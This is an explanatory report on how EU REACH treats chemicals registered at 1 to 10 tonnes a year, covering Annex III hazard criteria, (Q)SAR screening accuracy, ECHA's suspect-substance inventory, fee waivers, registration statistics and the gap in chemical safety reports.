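The Council accepted the idea of a targeted rule in its common position of 2006, but made the full data set longer. According to the European Parliament's summary of that position, the Council added requirements on acute toxicity and biodegradability because Annex VII would now apply to only a limited number of substances in the band.

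### Later changes to the wording

The EU has amended Annex III since 2006 but kept its basic structure. It first updated the wording to match the newer classification law, using terms such as categories 1A and 1B, and "mixtures" instead of "preparations", as REACH Online's *Annex III* shows.

A regulation of December 2018 made a more substantial change by adding nanoforms, which are forms of a substance made up of particles mostly between 1 and 100 nanometres across. The amended text appears in *Criteria for substances registered in quantities between 1 and 10 tonnes*, on the UK government's legislation website. The wording is awkward, but it most naturally means that a substance with nanoforms satisfies H automatically unless the nanoforms dissolve in biological and environmental media. Such a substance needs full data if it also has dispersive uses, even when no model or study indicates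 a hazard.

### What phase-in status means for new registrations

Phase-in status originally gave companies more time to register, a benefit that ended in 2018. It was less clear whether the reduced data requirements, which also depended on phase-in status, should end too. REACH sets no end date for the status, as noted in German slides on the website of the state of Baden-Württemberg.

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* (2019) confirms that the reduced requirements under Article 12(1)(b) of REACH continue after the transitional period. The Commission reasoned that, for equal treatment, companies that join or update an existing low-volume registration should not face heavier requirements than those that filed before the deadline. The same regulation ended other advantages of phase-in status after 31 December 2019, including the use of a three-year average to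 calculate volumes before registration.

Phase-in status belongs to the substance, so a firm that has never handled a chemical before can still use the reduced requirements if the chemical is in the EINECS inventory. For the smaller groups of phase-in substances outside EINECS, the firm needs documents such as old order sheets, stock lists or labels to prove the status.

*List of Substances Not Benefitting from Reduced Information Requirements Removed* (2023), a summary of an ECHA notice by the software company Lisam, confirms that companies could still register this way after ECHA withdrew its inventory of suspected substances.

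A company that starts making five tonnes a year of a chemical today can submit reduced data if the chemical is in EINECS and shows no sign of hazard. If the chemical was instead invented in 2015, the company must submit full Annex VII data, including the tests on skin, bacteria and water fleas, even if the chemical shows no sign of hazard. EINECS is closed to new entries, so the newer chemical can't qualify for reduced data later, however safe it proves to be.

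## How a substance comes under suspicion

A company can get a first idea of an untested chemical's hazards from its molecular structure, tests on similar chemicals, old studies, or problems that users have noticed. Under Annex III, any of these can be enough to require full data. Only computer models, though, are fast enough to screen a whole market. One model can typically make predictions for thousands of substances in a few hours (Wedebye 2022, *Danish (Q)SAR Database*).

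### From structure to prediction

(Q)SAR models are based on the idea that molecules with similar structures have similar properties. A user enters the structure in a software-readable form such as SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. The model then applies either rules or statistics.

*Rule-based models* search for structural alerts, which are fragments of a molecule that chemists associate with a toxic effect. Honma (2020), in *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, traces the idea to James and Elisabeth Miller, who proposed in the 1960s that many carcinogens are electrophilic, meaning they are short of electrons and bond readily with electron-rich molecules such as DNA. John Ashby later studied 222 chemicals from the US National Toxicology Program and identified 18 alerts that correlated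 strongly with cancer in rodents.

*Statistical models* describe each molecule with numbers, such as its weight, solubility and electrical properties. Machine learning then finds the combinations associated with positive test results in a training set of chemicals.

A rule-based model shows which fragment of a molecule triggered an alert, so an expert can check the reasoning, but it can't detect a harmful fragment that nobody has yet linked to harm. A statistical model can pick up patterns that nobody has explained, but it is less reliable for chemicals outside its applicability domain, meaning those unlike the chemicals in its training set. The international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines calls for one model of each type, according to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*.

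Experts can also compare a substance directly with a structurally similar one that has been tested, a method known as read-across. Finding one takes skill. ECHA warned companies that they couldn't search its list of suspected substances by structure and would have to recognise a similar chemical from its name.

ECHA tells companies to gather all existing information before they use a model, and to prefer reliable test results to predictions. A company that wants to use an old report to fill a gap in its physicochemical data has to check that the tested sample matches its own substance and that the method was sound. A suspicion can rest on much weaker evidence, as in ECHA's scenario with the poorly reported study.

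### One alert, from molecule to prediction

Tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, or TDBPP, is a brominated flame retardant. Its molecule has a phosphate group at the centre and three short carbon chains, each with bromine atoms on two neighbouring carbons. A panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) examined it in *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants* (2026). The prediction went through these steps:

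1. The panel used the OECD QSAR Toolbox, free software that a laboratory in Burgas, Bulgaria, develops under the coordination of ECHA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).
2. The Toolbox compared the structure with its library of alerts. The neighbouring bromine atoms matched an alert called "Vicinal Dihaloalkanes", which covers carbon chains with halogen atoms on two adjacent carbons.
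3. The Toolbox links this alert to DNA adducts, which form when a chemical attaches itself to DNA. Adducts can cause errors when a cell copies its DNA, so the alert points to mutations.
4. A different set of rules in the Toolbox produced a second alert, for a phosphorus-containing group with electrophilic sites.
5. The panel then turned to VEGA, a separate collection of models. Three of them predicted that TDBPP would cause mutations in bacteria. The panel accepted the predictions mainly because the models had data on similar substances, for which measured and predicted results agreed.
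6. Bacterial tests on TDBPP already existed, and their results were consistent with the prediction.

For an untested substance, the last step isn't possible. A company making five tonnes a year would have two alerts, three matching predictions and no measurement. Under ECHA's guidance, that would indicate a possible mutagen, so the company would have to submit full data however contained the use was.

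Some alerts are less reliable than this one. In *Safety assessment of the substance (2E,2′E)‐2,4,8,10‐tetraoxaspiro…*, which concerns an additive for plastic food packaging, two impurities triggered a Toolbox alert for mutations in live animals. The assessors disregarded the alert because earlier research had shown it to be "devoid of predictive value".

Alerts are also poor at separating the harmful members of a chemical family from the harmless ones. Some aromatic amines, for example, cause mutations and others don't. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* tested four commercial tools on aromatic amines that were not in the tools' training data. The tools were right 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance.

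### How accurate the models are

Models that predict toxicity are easiest to judge on the Ames test, the bacterial mutation test in Annex VII, because far more results exist for it than for any other toxicity test. The test uses bacteria that can't grow under the test conditions unless they mutate, so growth after exposure to a chemical suggests that the chemical causes mutations.

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful substances that a model flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless substances that it correctly leaves alone.

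The largest blind trial of tools that predict Ames test results ran from 2014 to 2017. Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences gave 12 developers the structures of 12,140 chemicals but withheld the Ames results until the developers had submitted their predictions. About 14% of the chemicals were mutagenic. Honma reports that the 17 tools identified a little over half of these on average, and that only 31% to 41% of their positive predictions were correct.

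In a second trial, on less familiar chemicals, average sensitivity fell to 46%, according to Umansky, Woods and colleagues (2026), in *AmesNet*. Their model, AmesNet, accounts for which bacterial strain a laboratory uses and whether it adds liver extract to imitate human metabolism. It reached 72% on a different set of unfamiliar chemicals. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* (2025) reports about 91% for both measures, but its model was tested on the chemicals used to build it.

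| Models and test chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tools, first blind trial (averages of three rounds) | 57–58% | 78–84% |
| Four commercial tools, unfamiliar aromatic amines | 35–63% | 50–91% |
| AmesNet, unfamiliar chemicals | 72% | About 90% |
| 2025 model, its own chemicals | 91% | 91% |

The specificity for AmesNet follows from its balanced accuracy of 81%, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A high sensitivity can be misleading on its own. DeepAmes, a model from the US Food and Drug Administration, has a reported sensitivity of 87% but a balanced accuracy of 52%. By the same calculation, its specificity is about 17%, so it would flag about five out of six harmless chemicals.

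Overall accuracy is misleading too. So few of the chemicals in the first trial were mutagenic that a model that never flagged anything would have been 86% accurate. The models tested averaged 75% to 80%, which Honma points out is close to the roughly 85% agreement between laboratories that repeat the Ames test.

For cancer and reproductive harm, the evidence behind the models is thinner. *A Statistical Exploration of QSAR Models in Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) used predictions for pesticides and their breakdown products because most of these chemicals had no measured cancer data, so nobody could check most of the predictions. In its *Updated Scientific Opinion on the risks for animal and human health* (2026), on a group of fungal toxins, EFSA's panel used models only to predict Ames results because it didn't find the models reliable enough for these toxins' more complex effects.

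Reproductive toxicity covers many kinds of harm, from reduced fertility to birth defects, and a chemical can cause them in many ways. *Perspective on applicability of data-driven machine learning computational new approach methodologies* (2026) reviews thirteen efforts to model it with machine learning. Ten of the publications gave too little information for others to use the model.

Small test sets make the accuracy of such models hard to establish. *Multi-task deep learning models for mechanism-based prediction of developmental and reproductive toxicity* (2026) tested its models on 91 chemicals, only 16 of which were negative. Each of the three effects had only five or six negatives, so misclassifying one would change the specificity for that effect by 17 to 20 percentage points.

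Computer models are also weak on chromosome damage. *Applicability of In Silico New Approach Methods for the Risk Assessment* (2025), a study of tattoo inks, notes that many models predict mutations but only a few predict chromosome damage. A chemical can therefore be predicted negative by every model of the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, and still damage chromosomes.

The models also can't reliably be used to distinguish category 1B from category 2. When Danish researchers screened REACH substances, they assigned predicted carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants to category 2. On a strict reading of Annex III, substances in that category would require full data only if their use is dispersive.

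### ECHA's inventory of suspected substances

Before the 2018 deadline, thousands of companies with low-volume chemicals had to decide whether Annex III applied. ECHA recognised that proving it didn't apply took a lot of work and expertise, especially for small firms. It therefore planned an inventory of substances that it had evidence might meet the criteria.

ECHA took its evidence from the EU's official list of classified substances, public databases of test results, and (Q)SAR predictions, including alerts in the OECD QSAR Toolbox. Wedebye says ECHA also used structures and predictions from the Danish (Q)SAR Database. For test results and predictions, ECHA concentrated on substances that companies had pre-registered but not yet registered, since companies might register them by 2018.

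ECHA expected about 70,000 entries. The inventory it published in May 2016 had 64,899, according to EPOnline's *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory*.

The number of pre-registered substances helps show what share of the market this was. ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008) gives a first count of about 150,000 substances, from 2.75 million pre-registrations by 65,000 companies. An updated list had about 143,000, according to analytica-world's *ECHA publishes an updated list of pre-registered substances*. The inventory flagged the equivalent of 45% of the substances on the updated list.

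The percentage is approximate because the two lists don't match exactly. Companies had already registered some of the pre-registered substances by 2016, and some officially classified substances in the inventory may never have been pre-registered. The pre-registration list also overstated the real market, as ECHA never expected companies to register everything on it.

The share was probably higher among substances that models could assess. Most models need a single, well-defined structure, so they can't assess many minerals, plant extracts or complex mixtures from oil refining. According to ECHA, the Danish database contains about 72,000 pre-registered substances, roughly half the total.

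Other screening exercises flagged similar or larger shares. An earlier Danish list, from 2001, gave predicted classifications to 20,624 of 46,707 substances (44%). In *Advisory self-classifications for 54,135 substances based on (Q)SAR predictions*, Nikolov, Tyle and colleagues (2018) assigned at least one hazard class to 68% of the 80,085 substances they screened, even though they never relied on a positive result from only one system.

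One reason for such high shares is that many chemicals do irritate skin or harm aquatic life. Another is that false alarms add up when a screen covers several hazards. Suppose a harmless substance goes through seven models, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the models' errors were independent, the substance would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁷). Real models share data and methods, so their errors overlap and the figure would be lower.

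The inventory had no legal force of its own. ECHA called the entries indicative and said the list wouldn't be exhaustive. A company whose substance was on it would "most likely" need full data but could argue otherwise in its dossier. The check also covered impurities, additives and other constituents, so a minor constituent could have a warning even if the main substance had none.

### False alarms and missed hazards

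The chance that a flagged substance is actually hazardous depends partly on how common the hazard is. Suppose a model screens 10,000 substances for a serious property that 5% of them have. The model's sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 80%, close to the averages in the first Ames trial.

The model flags 300 of the 500 hazardous substances and misses the other 200. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 harmless ones and clears the remaining 7,600. False alarms therefore make up 86% of its 2,200 flags.

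The table repeats the calculation for a more common and a rarer hazard.

| Hazardous substances in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | False alarms as a share of flags | Hazardous share of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (15%) | 900 | 1,700 | 600 | 65% | 8.1% |
| 500 (5%) | 300 | 1,900 | 200 | 86% | 2.6% |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 1,980 | 40 | 97% | 0.5% |

The first row is close to the Ames trial, in which about 15% of the chemicals were mutagenic and 59% to 69% of the flags were false. For rarer hazards, most of the same model's flags are false.

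Using two models reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the 5% case, if the models' errors are independent, treating a substance as suspect only when both models flag it cuts false alarms from 1,900 to 380 but raises missed hazards from 200 to 320. If one flag is enough, missed hazards fall to 80 but false alarms rise to 3,420. The Danish researchers leaned towards the first approach by requiring agreement. The guideline on impurities in medicines leans towards the second, because it rules out further testing only when both models find nothing.

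Under Annex III, a false alarm means a company must pay for tests or expert arguments. For a suspected carcinogen, even the full data set may not settle the matter. When a hazard is missed, the company has no added costs at first because it can file reduced data, without the tests that might have revealed a problem.

### Screening for PBT and vPvB substances

PBT screening flags far fewer substances. After its 2016 work on the inventory, ECHA suggested that a cost study assume screening would identify 2.7% of all substances as potentially PBT or vPvB. The European Commission combined this with a 2002 estimate by the European Chemicals Bureau, ECHA's forerunner in this work, that about 20% of potential PBT substances are in fact PBT.

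At these rates, 10,000 substances would give 270 flags, of which 54 would be confirmed cases and 216 (80%) false alarms. That share is not much better than in the 5% example above, but the general model produced almost nine times as many false alarms from the same number of substances, and so would affect more companies.

PBT screening can be this selective because a substance must meet several conditions at once, and although many harmless chemicals meet one, few meet them all. Brooke and Burns (2010) set out the usual conditions in *Environmental prioritisation of low production volume substances under REACH*. Models must predict that the substance breaks down slowly, over months, and it must dissolve at least 30,000 times better in octanol than in water (a log Kow of 4.5). One sign of toxicity is that less than 0.1 milligrams per litre harms half the aquatic organisms in a short test.

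Their own screening, for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, produced a similar rate. Of 7,829 substances with volumes between 10 and 1,000 tonnes a year, they identified 184 candidates, or 2.4%. They stressed that none of these were confirmed PBT or vPvB substances, and that companies might hold data that would change the results.

The 2.7% and 20% are planning assumptions, not rates measured by following a group of flagged substances through testing. They also don't show how many PBT substances the screening misses, which would require testing some substances it didn't flag.

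### Why absence from the list is weak evidence of safety

A substance's absence from the inventory is weak evidence that it isn't hazardous. In the 5% example, a negative result from the model lowers the chance of a hazard only from 5% to 2.6%.

Absence from a list means even less, because a model may never have assessed the substance. Suppose the model can assess only half of the 10,000 substances and flags 1,100, leaving 8,900 off the list. Those 8,900 include 100 hazardous substances that the model missed and 250 that it never assessed. The hazardous share of the unlisted substances is therefore 3.9%, only about a fifth lower than the share among all 10,000.

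EFSA's panel allows for the same asymmetry when it uses models. In its opinion on fungal toxins, it accepted positive Ames predictions of moderate reliability for further evaluation but required good reliability for negative ones. One plausible way for the chemical to cause mutations is enough to support a positive prediction, but a negative prediction is justified only if every such way can be ruled out.

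In ECHA's guide, the substance isn't in the inventory in five of the seven example scenarios that require full data.

The guide also shows how much more a company should do. In one scenario, two industrial firms have used a substance for years without any sign of harm to workers or the environment. The substance's manufacturer still checks other companies' registrations and classifications, the official EU list, public test data, similar substances and the Danish models. It concludes that reduced data are enough only after finding nothing in any of these sources.

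The inventory also became outdated. Models and test data had advanced since 2016, but the inventory still had the same 64,899 entries at its April 2021 update, according to Chemycal's *ECHA compiled an inventory of substances likely to meet the criteria*.

ECHA removed the list in May 2023. It had created the list to help with registrations for the 2018 deadline, according to its weekly update of 10 May, reproduced by BIVDA (2023), a British trade association for diagnostics companies. Lisam's summary of the fuller notice adds that new information or predictive methods might have emerged since then. The Annex III criteria still apply, so a company that wants to submit reduced data now has to search for signs of hazard without ECHA's list as a starting point.

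## Who decides, who checks, and how often the exemption was used

Each company judges whether Annex III applies to its own substance, and nobody rules on the question before the company files its registration. This was true even while ECHA's inventory existed. A company that wants to submit reduced data has to give its reasons in the dossier, and ECHA can challenge them later.

### How a company decides

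Suppose a company plans to import four tonnes a year of an old dye that furniture restorers use in wood stain. The decision scheme in ECHA's 2017 guide would take it through roughly these steps:

1. The company gathers what is already known about the dye's hazards.
2. If it already has data on everything in Annex VII, it submits a full dossier. It would have to hand over those data anyway, so the exemption would save it no tests.
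3. If it has gaps, it checks whether the dye is in the inventory, a step that disappeared with the inventory in 2023.
4. If the dye is listed, the company can accept the warning and submit full data, or gather its own evidence that the warning is wrong.
5. It decides whether the dye meets either of the two Annex III criteria. If it does, full data are due.
6. If the dye meets neither, the company can submit reduced data, or submit the full set voluntarily and save the registration fee.

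Step 5 is the difficult step for this company. Furniture restorers are professional users outside industrial sites, so the dye has dispersive uses, and one sign of mild skin irritation would be enough to require full data.

If the company finds nothing it can't rebut, it records its reasoning in section 14 of the dossier, "Annex III criteria". (The section numbers come from IUCLID, the program companies use to prepare dossiers.) ECHA tells companies to write down what information was available, what they checked and how they reached their conclusion, and to keep the record for inspectors. A company that relies on contained use also makes that claim in section 14.

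A company that submits full data doesn't have to argue about Annex III unless it also wants the fee waived. An importer unsure about its dye can therefore pay for the tests instead, which may appeal to a small firm with no toxicologist.

### What ECHA checks when a dossier arrives

Every new registration goes through a completeness check. According to ECHA's 2021 guidance, the check establishes whether all the required information is there and "does not assess the quality of the information". Software does part of the check, and companies can run the same software before they file. Since 2016, ECHA staff have also checked some parts by hand.

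The guidance refers companies to a separate, regularly updated document for the parts that staff check, so the guidance alone doesn't show whether anyone reads section 14. Even if someone does, a completeness check is a poor way to catch a bad argument, because a reviewer can see that a company has written "no indication of hazard" but would have to repeat the company's search to find out whether that is true.

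ECHA answers within three weeks. A company with an incomplete dossier generally has four months and one chance to fix it. If the company fails, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee, and the company can't legally make or import the substance at one tonne or more. By April 2019, ECHA had rejected about 1% of the dossiers for the 2018 deadline, according to its *General Report 2018* (2019), although it was still waiting for missing information on others.

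### What happens if a claim is wrong

ECHA tests an Annex III claim through a *compliance check*, in which it examines whether a dossier meets the legal requirements. Article 41 of REACH lets ECHA check any registration and lists Annex III among the provisions it can check against. If ECHA decides that the furniture dye does meet the Annex III criteria, it can order the company to supply the missing Annex VII data by a set date.

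The deadline includes 90 days for companies that share a registration to agree on who will run the tests. A company that isn't ready in time must still update its dossier, explain the delay and say when the results will come. National authorities may take the explanation into account before starting enforcement.

The company has three months to appeal, and an appeal suspends the order. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008), as amended in 2025, sets the fee for such an appeal at €8,574, or €5,381 for small and medium-sized companies. ECHA refunds the fee if the company wins. For a large company, the appeal fee is about four times the fee for registering the substance.

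A company that receives a draft decision can also avoid the tests if it stops making or importing the substance. Its registration then lapses, and it would need a new one to start again at one tonne or more. An importer with a weak claim could therefore sell its dye for years on reduced data and leave the market when ECHA objects.

ECHA can also reopen the completeness check after it has granted a registration, a power that its Board of Appeal clarified in case A-022-2013. If the company doesn't supply what is missing, ECHA revokes the registration. ECHA could presumably reopen the check for a reduced dossier with nothing in section 14, but a dossier with a plausible but mistaken argument seems more likely to call for a compliance check.

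Published cases of a failed Annex III claim are hard to find. The nearest example is a different kind of case, a *Decision on a compliance check* in which ECHA ordered the registrants of acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin) to supply two Annex VII tests, on the growth of algae and on ready biodegradability. The dossier dated from April 2013, and the data were due in January 2025. A company whose Annex III claim failed could face a similar order, possibly years after submitting its dossier.

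The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies' claims are sound, because ECHA has concentrated on larger volumes. In ten years of evaluation up to 2017, ECHA checked 1,350 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes (7.3% of that band) and 430 between 100 and 1,000 tonnes (3.8%). From 2015 it focused on data that help identify substances of very high concern. Most of those studies aren't required at 1 to 10 tonnes.

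### The fee waiver

Under Article 74(2) of REACH, reproduced in *Fees and Charges* (2017), a company need not pay a fee to register a substance at 1 to 10 tonnes if the dossier contains the full Annex VII information. The article sets no condition about Annex III. Read literally, it would also exempt the maker of a suspected carcinogen from the fee, since that company must submit the full Annex VII information.

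ECHA reads the rule more narrowly. Its *Who is entitled to a fee waiver?* limits the waiver to phase-in substances that don't meet the Annex III criteria and whose registrants supply the full data voluntarily. It relies on recital 34 of REACH, which calls for incentives to provide data that the law doesn't require. This reading makes sense as policy, because a company that has to run the tests doesn't need a reward for doing so. But it fits the fee regulation less well, because the regulation repeats the unconditional waiver and the fee it sets for this tonnage band is for dossiers that lack some of the Annex VII information.

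Under ECHA's reading, two companies can submit the same tests on similar substances, yet only the one whose substance is under suspicion pays the fee. The waiver and the exemption therefore depend on the same judgement. A company has to claim the waiver when it files, and ECHA can ask for evidence at any time. If the company can't show that it qualifies, it owes the full fee and an administrative charge.

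The fees are small. The European Commission currently charges €2,078 at 1 to 10 tonnes for a company that registers alone and €1,558 for one that registers jointly with others. Micro-enterprises, the smallest size class, pay €87 or €65. Large companies paid less at the 2018 deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/864* (2015) set the standard fee for intermediates at €1,739 alone and €1,304 jointly, and today the intermediates fee is the same as the fee for 1 to 10 tonnes.

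### When reduced data save money

If a substance meets neither criterion, a company saves money by submitting reduced data when its share of the cost of the missing tests is more than the fee. For example, if the missing tests cost a hypothetical €20,000 in total and the companies registering the substance split the cost equally, each company's share is €20,000 divided by the number of companies.

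| Companies sharing the tests | Test cost for each | Fee waived, large company | Fee waived, micro-enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20,000 | €2,078 | €87 |
| 10 | €2,000 | €1,558 | €65 |
| 20 | €1,000 | €1,558 | €65 |

A large company registering alone would save almost €18,000 by submitting reduced data. If 13 or more companies shared the cost of the tests, each large one would do better by paying its share and claiming the fee waiver. A micro-enterprise would need more than 300 partners before the waiver covered its share. The waiver therefore gives the smallest firms the least incentive to submit full data, because the law already sets their fee so low.

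Groups of 13 registrants were probably unusual. ECHA received 26,081 dossiers for 4,449 substances at the 2018 deadline, or about six per substance. These totals include substances between 10 and 100 tonnes. Some substances will have had dozens of registrants and many only one.

The cost comparison changes if a company already has most of the data. In ECHA's example of the corrosive substance, only three tests were missing. A company can also fill some gaps with read-across from a similar chemical or other adaptations that REACH allows. If only one cheap test remains, even a lone registrant could save money by using the waiver.

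These sums leave out the work of justifying the company's Annex III judgement, which it must be able to defend whether it submits reduced data or claims the waiver. It can avoid that work only by supplying full data and paying the fee. That could still be reasonable for a firm that would otherwise have to hire a consultant and might later face a compliance check.

### How many substances had reduced data

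Before the 2018 deadline, nobody knew how many companies would use the exemption, so two studies for the European Commission, begun in 2014 and 2017, simulated the registrations. A third study used ECHA's actual records, and the Commission's 2020 review included some of the results.

At the end of 2019, companies had registered 9,520 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes. Only 256 of them, or 2.7%, had physicochemical data alone. The other 9,264 had full Annex VII data.

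| Substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes, end of 2019 | Number | Of which CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, also registered above 10 tonnes | 3,520 | 209 |
| Full data, registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 5,744 | 85 |
| Physicochemical data only | 256 | None |
| Total | 9,520 | 294 |

The 2.7% figure understates how often the exemption was used. For the 3,520 substances in the first row, at least one company had to submit full Annex VII data because of its volume, whatever Annex III required. Excluding those substances, 256 of the remaining 6,000 (4.3%) had reduced data.

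These are counts of substances. Companies normally register the same substance jointly and share one set of hazard data, so the figures don't show how many companies relied on the exemption.

### Why so few

Some of the 6,000 substances were never eligible for reduced data, because only phase-in substances qualify. ECHA's records also include substances that companies had notified as new under the older law. These notified substances made up 11 of the 85 CMR substances registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes, or 13%. The share could be quite different for other substances, and the Commission's review doesn't give it. The table shows how much this share matters.

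| Share of the 6,000 that could never qualify | Substances left | Share of those with reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 4.3% |
| A quarter | 4,500 | 5.7% |
| Half | 3,000 | 8.5% |
| Three quarters | 1,500 | 17.1% |

Even in the last row, more than four in five eligible substances had full data. Ineligibility could account for a large part of the 5,744, but it can't explain why so few of the eligible substances had reduced data.

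Hazard explains some of the rest. Known CMR substances account for only 85 of the 5,744 (1.5%), so most of the effect must come from suspected hazards and from milder ones in products with dispersive uses. That could include many substances, because ECHA accepts even limited evidence as an indication of hazard. The Danish screening of 2018 predicted at least one hazard class for 68% of the substances it covered.

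That would still leave 32% with no predicted hazard. If half of the 6,000 were eligible and the Danish rate applied to them, about 960 would have had no predicted hazard, almost four times the 256 that had reduced data. More should have qualified because their uses were contained. But companies also had to consider old studies and customer complaints, which would have ruled some out. The estimate is rough, but it suggests many companies supplied full data on substances that could have had the exemption.

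Existing data probably explain much of this, because the exemption offers little benefit for a well-studied chemical. A substance registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes in 2019 may also have had a larger producer a few years earlier, whose tests remained available to other registrants.

The fee waiver is a weaker explanation. It could have changed a company's decision where only one or two tests were missing or where many companies shared the cost, but it would rarely have led a lone importer to buy a whole set of tests.

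The inventory may have had more influence. It was online throughout the two years before the 2018 deadline, and a company whose substance was listed had to argue against ECHA's own evidence to submit reduced data. Companies with unlisted substances still had to do the search. Both groups had reason to fear that ECHA would later disagree and that they would have to pay for the tests anyway.

The count can't show how much each of these mattered. ECHA ought to be able to narrow it down, because companies claim the waiver and record their Annex III reasoning in their dossiers. The Commission's review doesn't report the number of waivers, which would show how many full data sets were voluntary.

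The count also leaves out chemicals that companies stopped selling. Registrations in 2018 came to 47% of ECHA's initial forecast. ECHA had heard of no market disruption, and its forecast may have been too high, but some companies may have dropped a product because they couldn't afford full data and doubted they could justify reduced data. Parliament had created the exemption partly to prevent such withdrawals.

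### What "full" data are worth

"Full" describes which information requirements a dossier addresses, not whether a laboratory ran every test or whether the results are reliable. A dossier can pass the completeness check with an old study, a comparison with another chemical or a reason for omitting the test, and any of these might fail a compliance check.

There is little direct evidence on the quality of dossiers at 1 to 10 tonnes. The *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) describes a study that tracked data quality for a set of reference chemicals, starting before REACH. The study found a clear improvement over both 2007 and 2012. But the 94 chemicals examined in detail came mostly from the high and medium volume groups, and the study predates the 2018 deadline, when most low-volume dossiers were due.

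The German environment agency's studies of data availability have the same limitation. The third part, in Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), covers substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and the earlier parts cover larger volumes.

The best available assessment that includes the low-volume dossiers comes from ECHA, which reviewed all the registrations after the last deadline. It found the situation significantly better than before REACH, but the information was still too poor to draw immediate conclusions about many substances. ECHA did not give separate results for each tonnage band. At the time, it aimed to decide by 2020 how to deal with every substance registered at 100 tonnes or more, so smaller volumes were left for later.

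Under a joint plan with the Commission, ECHA is due to finish screening all the 1 to 100 tonne registrations submitted for the final deadline by 2027. If it publishes separate results for the lowest band, they would give the first broad picture of the quality of the 5,744 full data sets, and perhaps of whether the reasons given for the 256 reduced ones are valid.

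## What low volume still excuses, and attempts to change it

Full Annex VII data describe a substance's hazards, but not how people can use it safely. From 10 tonnes a year, a registrant must also assess safe use and record the results in a chemical safety report. Below 10 tonnes, registrants have no such duty, even if the substance is a known carcinogen. Neither hazard-based trigger changes this, because Annex III only adds tests and Article 23 only brought forward a registration deadline.

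### What the report contains

A chemical safety report starts with the substance's identity, uses, classification and behaviour in the environment. The registrant then assesses the physical, health and environmental hazards and checks whether the substance is PBT or vPvB. If there are health or environmental hazards, the registrant must estimate exposure for each use, including its customers' uses, and judge whether the risks are under control.

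This work produces *exposure scenarios*, which describe the working conditions and protective measures that make a use safe. The registrant attaches them to the safety data sheet it sends to customers.

For some hazards, the registrant can calculate an exposure level below which it expects no harm. The European Commission expects almost none of the CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes to have such a level, so their reports would have to aim at preventing exposure altogether, for example with closed equipment. Writing the report wouldn't require toxicity tests beyond those in Annex VII, unless the PBT check raised a suspicion that the registrant had to investigate.

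### What users do without it

Suppose a company imports six tonnes a year of a hardener that is a category 1B carcinogen and sells it to 30 workshops. It only has to send the workshops an ordinary safety data sheet with general advice, whereas if it imported 12 tonnes a year, it would have to work out how much of the hardener the workers might breathe in or touch and how to prevent it.

The workshops still have to protect their staff. Under the EU directive on carcinogens and mutagens at work, an employer must replace the substance if possible, otherwise use a closed system, and if that isn't technically possible either, reduce exposure to a minimum. Other directives require separate assessments for pregnant workers and young workers. All 30 workshops therefore do similar work with little information, and may choose different protective measures, some of which may not be adequate.

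The Commission counted 294 CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes. Other companies had registered 209 of these at higher volumes, so a chemical safety report already exists for them. Another 11 had gone through a comparable assessment under the older law, which left 74 with neither. A small importer's customers may still lack guidance on the other 220, because a larger company's report doesn't automatically reach them and may not cover their use.

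### Duties that apply at any volume

Some other parts of REACH have no tonnage threshold. If the EU puts a substance on the authorisation list, companies need permission to use any amount of it. Entries 28 to 30 of Annex XVII ban the sale of category 1A and 1B CMR substances to the general public, on their own or in mixtures, above set concentrations.

The consumer ban doesn't cover articles such as furniture or clothing. Suppliers of articles must tell business customers, and consumers who ask, if an article contains more than 0.1% by weight of a substance on the EU's list of substances of very high concern. Not every CMR substance is on that list. The missing report therefore matters mainly for workers and for consumers who handle articles containing the substance.

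### The reviews under Article 138

The legislators deliberately left the gap and told the Commission to review it. Under Article 138(1), the Commission had to decide whether to extend the chemical safety report requirement to low-volume CMR substances by June 2014 and to other low-volume substances by June 2019.

In its 2013 review of REACH, the European Commission concluded that it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to propose either this extension or new data requirements for low volumes. It then commissioned the simulation studies begun in 2014 and 2017. Both used the Monte Carlo method to build a market of virtual substances from repeated random draws.

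One of these early studies estimated that the band contained more than 100 still-unknown CMR substances and that the net benefit would be about €16.4 million. Such results depend heavily on their assumptions. The 2017 study, for example, assumed that each substance had between 20 and 200 *downstream users* (companies that use it in their own work), regardless of how many companies supplied it. The Commission later found that this wide range caused problems for the cost and benefit estimates.

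The European Commission published a review in October 2020, more than six years late. It used ECHA's records of real registrations instead, but still had to assume an average of six downstream users per registrant. The records cover only known hazards, so they can't confirm or refute the earlier estimate of unknown CMR substances.

The Commission estimated that extending the duty would affect 929 companies and cost €4.98 million in total. Registrants would pay €3.20 million of this, and downstream users would bear the rest, mostly from time spent describing how they use the substance. The estimated cost per substance averaged just under €17,000, with a median of about €12,000 and a range of €888 to €293,000.

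To show where the money would go, the table applies the Commission's unit costs to a hypothetical substance with no existing report, one registrant, one use and six downstream users.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| General information on the substance | €175 |
| More detailed summaries of existing studies | €550 |
| Hazard assessment, mostly done already | €225 |
| PBT and vPvB screening | €750 |
| Exposure and risk assessment for health | €3,250 |
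| Exposure and risk assessment for the environment | €2,000 |
| Communication with six users, at €700 each | €4,200 |
| Extended safety data sheet, with translations | €510 |
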